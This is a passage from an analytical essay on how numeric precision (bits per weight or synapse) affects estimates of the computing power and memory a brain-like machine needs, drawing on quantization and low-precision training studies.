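Its size depends on how the computing resources needed grow with the number of bits. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) assumes that they are proportional to bits, and notes that overheads usually make the real savings smaller. McKinstry states that energy and chip area fall with the square of the number of bits. The square comes from multiplication, because long multiplication takes one small product for each pair of digits. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers therefore takes 256 small products, two 8-bit numbers 64, and two 4-bit numbers 16. Addition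 takes only one step per digit. Carlsmith's simplest model uses additions, so proportional scaling fits it better, while a model that multiplies firing rates by synaptic strengths would be closer to the square.

The last column of this table shows how much faster a current chip runs at the lower precision. It uses NVIDIA's figures for one Rubin GPU, which performs 4 quadrillion operations per second at 16 bits, 17.5 quadrillion at 8 bits and 35 quadrillion at 4 bits.

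| Change in precision | Saving if cost is proportional to bits | Saving if cost is proportional to bits squared | Speed-up on a Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 8 bits | 2 times | 4 times | 4.4 times |
| 8 to 4 bits | 2 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| 16 to 4 bits | 4 times | 16 times | 8.75 times |

The chip's overall speed-up from 16 to 4 bits is between the values the two rules would give. Its speeds depend partly on how much of the chip NVIDIA chose to devote to each format, so they don't establish a general relationship between precision and speed.

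Suppose someone assumed 4 bits and then learned that hidden losses made 8 necessary. If hardware needs are proportional to the number of bits, the machine would need 2 times as much hardware as they had thought, and the reduction in hardware relative to 16 bits would fall from a factor of 4 to 2. If hardware needs are proportional to the square of the number of bits, the machine would need 4 times as much, and the reduction would fall from a factor of 16 to 4. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s spans a factor of 10,000, so on a logarithmic scale these corrections are about 8% and 15% of its width.

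Carlsmith's estimate would not change, because it already assumes 8 bits. Hidden losses would raise it only if they showed that 8 bits were too few, and 8-bit models lost little in most of the tests.

Other disagreements are much larger. Many earlier estimates assumed about 100 spikes per second at each synapse, at least 100 times Carlsmith's figure. Sarpeshkar (2010) counts at least 40 FLOPs per spike to reproduce how a spike's effect rises and fades, while the simplest model uses one. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrived, would make 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, and each could take several operations.

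Comparing a brain-compute estimate with a chip's speed at the wrong precision can also cause a larger error than the losses that perplexity and benchmarks miss. After guessing 8 bits, Carlsmith stops stating the precision of each figure. Readers who look up a chip's speed must then choose which precision to use from the specifications, and a Rubin GPU is about 1,000 times as fast at 4 bits as at 64.

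These scaling rules apply to digital circuits. In analogue devices, including synapses, Cannell estimates that each extra bit requires about four times as many charge carriers, and that one 8-bit multiplication takes about 100,000. Going from 4 to 8 bits would then take about 256 times as many. This could lead evolution to favor many imprecise synapses over fewer precise ones, and it would make the number of bits a major design choice for analogue brain-like chips.

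### Memory

Carlsmith estimates only operations, and assumes that the machine has enough memory to keep its arithmetic units busy. Memory is a separate requirement, and the number of bits affects it directly. A machine that stores one number per synapse would need the following amounts, with the number of Rubin GPUs that could hold them at 288 GB each:

| Bits per synapse | 10¹⁴ synapses | GPUs | 10¹⁵ synapses | GPUs |
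|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 200 TB | 694 | 2,000 TB | 6,944 |
| 8 | 100 TB | 347 | 1,000 TB | 3,472 |
| 4 | 50 TB | 174 | 500 TB | 1,736 |

The arithmetic needs far fewer GPUs than storing the weights does. At 8 bits and full speed, 10¹⁷ operations per second would take about six GPUs, and 10¹⁵ would take 6% of one. If such a machine keeps its weights in GPU memory, low precision helps mainly by saving storage. Going from 4 bits back to 8 would double the storage, adding 173 GPUs for the smaller brain and 1,736 for the larger, but the number of synapses is uncertain by a factor of ten.

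Memory has limited brain simulations. Carlsmith reports that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich could not store all the synaptic weights of one simulation. They would have taken up 10,000 terabytes, so the program had to regenerate the simulated brain's wiring at every time step.

Cannell made a similar calculation for GPUs of 2021. One GPU could perform the operations of a brain-sized network at the brain's speed but had less than a thousandth of the memory the network needed, so running it would take about 1,000 GPUs. Those GPUs could run about 1,000 copies at once, because the copies would share the same stored weights. Each copy would therefore account for much less memory, and using more bits per weight would add much less memory per copy. This works only if the copies share what they have learned, because networks that had learned different things would each need their own weights.

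A network that keeps learning may also need more bits than one that only runs. NVIDIA kept a 32-bit master copy of every weight in its 4-bit training runs. For 10¹⁴ synapses, such a copy would take 400 TB, eight times as much as the 4-bit weights, which would be a larger correction than the one for hidden losses. But the need for a master copy may reflect the training method more than learning itself, because synapses seem to learn while storing about 5 bits or fewer. Stochastic rounding can replace the master copy, because small updates still add up on average.

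### The argument from hidden loss to more bits

The argument for a higher number of bits is that quantized networks keep their headline scores at 4 bits but lose abilities that those scores barely reflect, and that because these abilities are part of general intelligence, general intelligence needs more than 4 bits.

There is good evidence that headline scores can miss losses, at least in small models with 4-bit activations, and that these losses go beyond trivia. Sathyanarayanan and Xu also tested three of their models on questions about documents of up to 8,000 tokens. With the best 4-bit settings for activations, perplexity rose by 7% to 16% and scores on these questions fell by 8% to 15%. Finding and combining information in a document is closer to what people mean by intelligence than naming a composer is. The researchers traced the loss of retrieval to a few dozen attention heads, the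 units that look up earlier tokens, but neither keeping those heads at 8 bits nor their other attempts at a targeted repair fixed it.

The argument's weak point is its conclusion, which follows only if a network needs more bits per number to regain the abilities it lost to quantization. Different training or more weights might also restore them.

### Training at low precision instead of rounding

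Rounding a finished network shows how many bits that network needs with that rounding method. It does not set a minimum for other networks, because training at 16 bits does not optimize a network to work after rounding. Models trained in 4 bits are the better test, and several of them perform well.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, measured the difference for stored facts. They trained small models from scratch on randomly generated biographies, each with a name and six attributes such as a birth date and an employer. Because the biographies were random, the researchers knew exactly how much information the texts contained, and could calculate from a model's predictions how many bits of it the model had learned. They gave every model more facts than it could store.

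A model rounded to 4 bits after training can store far fewer facts than one trained with 4-bit weights. A model with about 25 million weights stored 1.72 bits of facts per weight at 16 bits, but only 0.12 to 0.17 after rounding to 4 bits with each of four common methods. The same kind of model trained with 4-bit weights stored 1.00, and 1.23 with a better training schedule, which is 71% of the 16-bit figure.

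The gap may be a different size in larger language models. The models tested were tiny and filled to capacity, and the measure heavily penalises confident wrong predictions, so it may overstate how much information rounding destroyed. The models also kept their activations at 16 bits, so the experiment tested storage, not 4-bit arithmetic.

Someone who thinks more bits are necessary can reply that a 29% gap remains after training, and that low-precision training can cause hidden losses of its own. With three-valued weights, at about 1.58 bits each, the 25-million-weight model had only 1.58 times the perplexity of the 16-bit model but stored less than a tenth as many facts. Paudel and Sheshappanavar traced part of this shortfall to the training schedule. The usual schedule gradually lowers the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, throughout training. Models that spent too long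 at certain middling rates learned the facts and then appeared to lose them. Keeping the rate high until the last tenth of training raised storage from 0.155 to 0.412 bits per weight, which closed only about a sixth of the gap to the 16-bit model.

It is also unclear how much knowledge the models with the usual schedule had lost. Their whole rise in error came from the month of birth, which they had never learned to predict, and their other predictions hardly changed. A second measure of memory showed no drop. The study's more dramatic figures are therefore poor evidence that intelligence needs more bits. The gap that remains with the better schedule is stronger evidence, although Paudel and Sheshappanavar do not explain it.

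### Whether size protects a network

Larger networks often lose less when rounded, as the rare-word tests showed. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, while most of the models in these tests have fewer than 10¹¹ weights. If the trend continued, a network the size of a brain might lose almost nothing at 4 bits.

Kumar and colleagues give a formula for the rise in loss when someone rounds a finished network:

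rise in loss = C × (Dᵃ ÷ Nᵇ) × e^(−P/γ)

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, P is the number of bits after rounding, and the other symbols are fitted constants. Since a and b are similar, the damage depends mainly on the number of tokens per weight. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network trained on more text stores more information in each weight, so an error of the same size destroys more of it.

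A brain has far less training data per connection than a language model. Llama 3 8B trained on about 2,000 tokens per weight. Cannell estimates that a human life contains about 10 billion words or moments of perception and that the brain has about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, or one moment for every 20,000 synapses. Taken literally, the formula implies that a brain-sized network with a human lifetime of experience would tolerate rounding far better than any current language model. But this extrapolates far beyond the data, because Kumar and colleagues fitted their formulas to small models trained only on text, and a moment of sight and sound carries much more information than a token.

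In Paudel and Sheshappanavar's experiments with invented biographies, larger models tolerated low precision no better than smaller ones when the number of facts grew in step with the number of weights. With the better schedule, models with 10, 25 and 50 million three-valued weights stored 26%, 24% and 25% as much as their 16-bit counterparts. Large language models may tolerate rounding because they have capacity to spare. Nobody knows whether a brain does, so its size alone does not show that 4 bits would be enough.

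### More weights in place of more bits

A weight with b bits cannot store more than b bits of information. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which a model can only memorize, and found a capacity of about 3.5 bits per weight at 16-bit precision (*How much do language models memorize?*). Rounding a network that full to 2 bits per weight would lose at least 43% of its contents, whatever the method. The average is lower for real facts, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight from earlier work.

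This limits what one weight can hold, but a designer can add weights. Most of the bits in a 16-bit weight store very little. When Morris and colleagues doubled precision from 16 to 32 bits, capacity rose only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. Doubling the number of weights would have roughly doubled the model's total capacity.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar's results give a rough estimate of how many more weights a model needs when each weight has fewer bits. The storage column of this table shows how much storage a model would need to hold the same facts as the 16-bit model, if capacity grows in proportion to the number of weights. All the low-precision models used the better schedule.

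| Bits per weight | Facts stored (bits per weight) | Weights needed, compared with 16-bit | Total storage, compared with 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.720 | 1 | 100% |
| 8 | 1.684 | 1.02 | 51% |
| 4 | 1.229 | 1.40 | 35% |
| 3 | 0.898 | 1.92 | 36% |
| 1.58 | 0.412 | 4.17 | 41% |

The low-precision models all used 4 bits for their input and output token tables, so the 3-bit and 1.58-bit rows somewhat understate storage. Even so, 4 bits do at least as well as any other width, despite the lost capacity per weight. A designer could make up for the hidden loss by using 40% more weights at 4 bits, which would take less memory than the original number at 8 bits. For 10¹⁴ synapses, the weights would take 70 TB instead of 100 TB.

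Low precision also changes the number of operations here, since 40% more weights mean about 40% more operations. The discount from 16 to 4 bits would then be about 2.9 times instead of 4, or 11 times instead of 16. Correcting for the hidden loss would raise the estimate by a factor of 1.4, less than the factor of 2 or 4 from switching to 8 bits. The exchange rate comes from models with 25 million weights trained on invented facts, and the 4-bit figure is an average of only two runs, so the rate could be quite different at the scale of a brain.

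Studies of prediction error disagree about the best width. Kumar and colleagues treat bits and weights as interchangeable contributions to an "effective" number of weights:

effective weights = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

The benefit of added precision levels off as precision rises, and *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses the same idea. When weights, activations and attention all use the same precision, Kumar and colleagues find that 7 to 8 bits give the best results for a given amount of training compute. Below 4 bits, a model would have to be more than four times as large to perform as well. But *QuEST* (2025), which uses a more stable training method, finds the best trade-off at about 4 bits. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that the formula of Kumar and colleagues fits poorly for low-bit floating-point formats. The best bit width therefore seems to depend on the training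 method and the number format, and a better method could lower it again.

These three results may understate the case for more bits because they all use prediction error, which can miss lost knowledge. In the biography experiments, the schedule that an earlier study found best for prediction error preserved fewer facts than the schedule with the shorter final phase. Extra weights that restore a network's average prediction error may not restore its rare facts, its long-document skills or its weaker languages. Nobody has yet measured how many extra weights make up for fewer bits on each of these abilities separately.

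### Whether lost facts are lost intelligence

A person who forgets an obscure composer does not become less intelligent. Similarly, if quantization mainly removes rare details and leaves the ability to think intact, that loss may have little bearing on how many bits intelligence needs.

*Bits and Memories* (Sasi, 2026) offers some support for this. Sasi tested three Pythia models, whose developers have published passages that each model memorized from its training data. Sasi gave each model the first 32 tokens of these passages and checked whether it reproduced the next 32 exactly. Sasi also measured general capability, defined as the original model's perplexity divided by the quantized model's. When quantized to 4-bit NF4, the billion-weight model kept 96% of its capability on this measure but only 72% of its memorized passages. Every quantized version of all three models lost a larger share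 of its memorized passages than of its capability.

But this definition of capability makes the argument circular, because perplexity may be missing other losses too. The test of memory is also much stricter than the test of capability, because one wrong token in 32 counts as a complete failure. An extra error on about 1% of tokens would be enough to reduce exact copies to 72%, so much of the gap could come from the scoring. Sasi also concludes that larger models keep more of their memorized text, but the shares were 39%, 27% and 72% from the smallest model to the largest, so the middle one kept the least.

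Whether losing facts matters also depends on what the estimate is for. Carlsmith asks how much computing power would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain does. Many of those tasks need knowledge, and a doctor who forgot a quarter of the rare diseases would be worse at the job. But a large language model probably stores far more facts than any one person, so it could lose a quarter of the rare ones and still exceed a person's knowledge in most fields. The loss matters even less for a machine that can look things up.

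This defence does not cover the other losses. Reading a long document, following a proof and working in Swahili all take more than storing rare facts, and a machine that was much worse than a human at them could not make up the difference with a reference library. If these losses persisted in large networks trained at 4 bits, even with extra weights, that would be good evidence that 4 bits are too few. So far, the best tests of such networks have found losses of a few points in some languages and on some long inputs, and little or no loss in reasoning. None of these tests measured whether extra weights would remove the losses.
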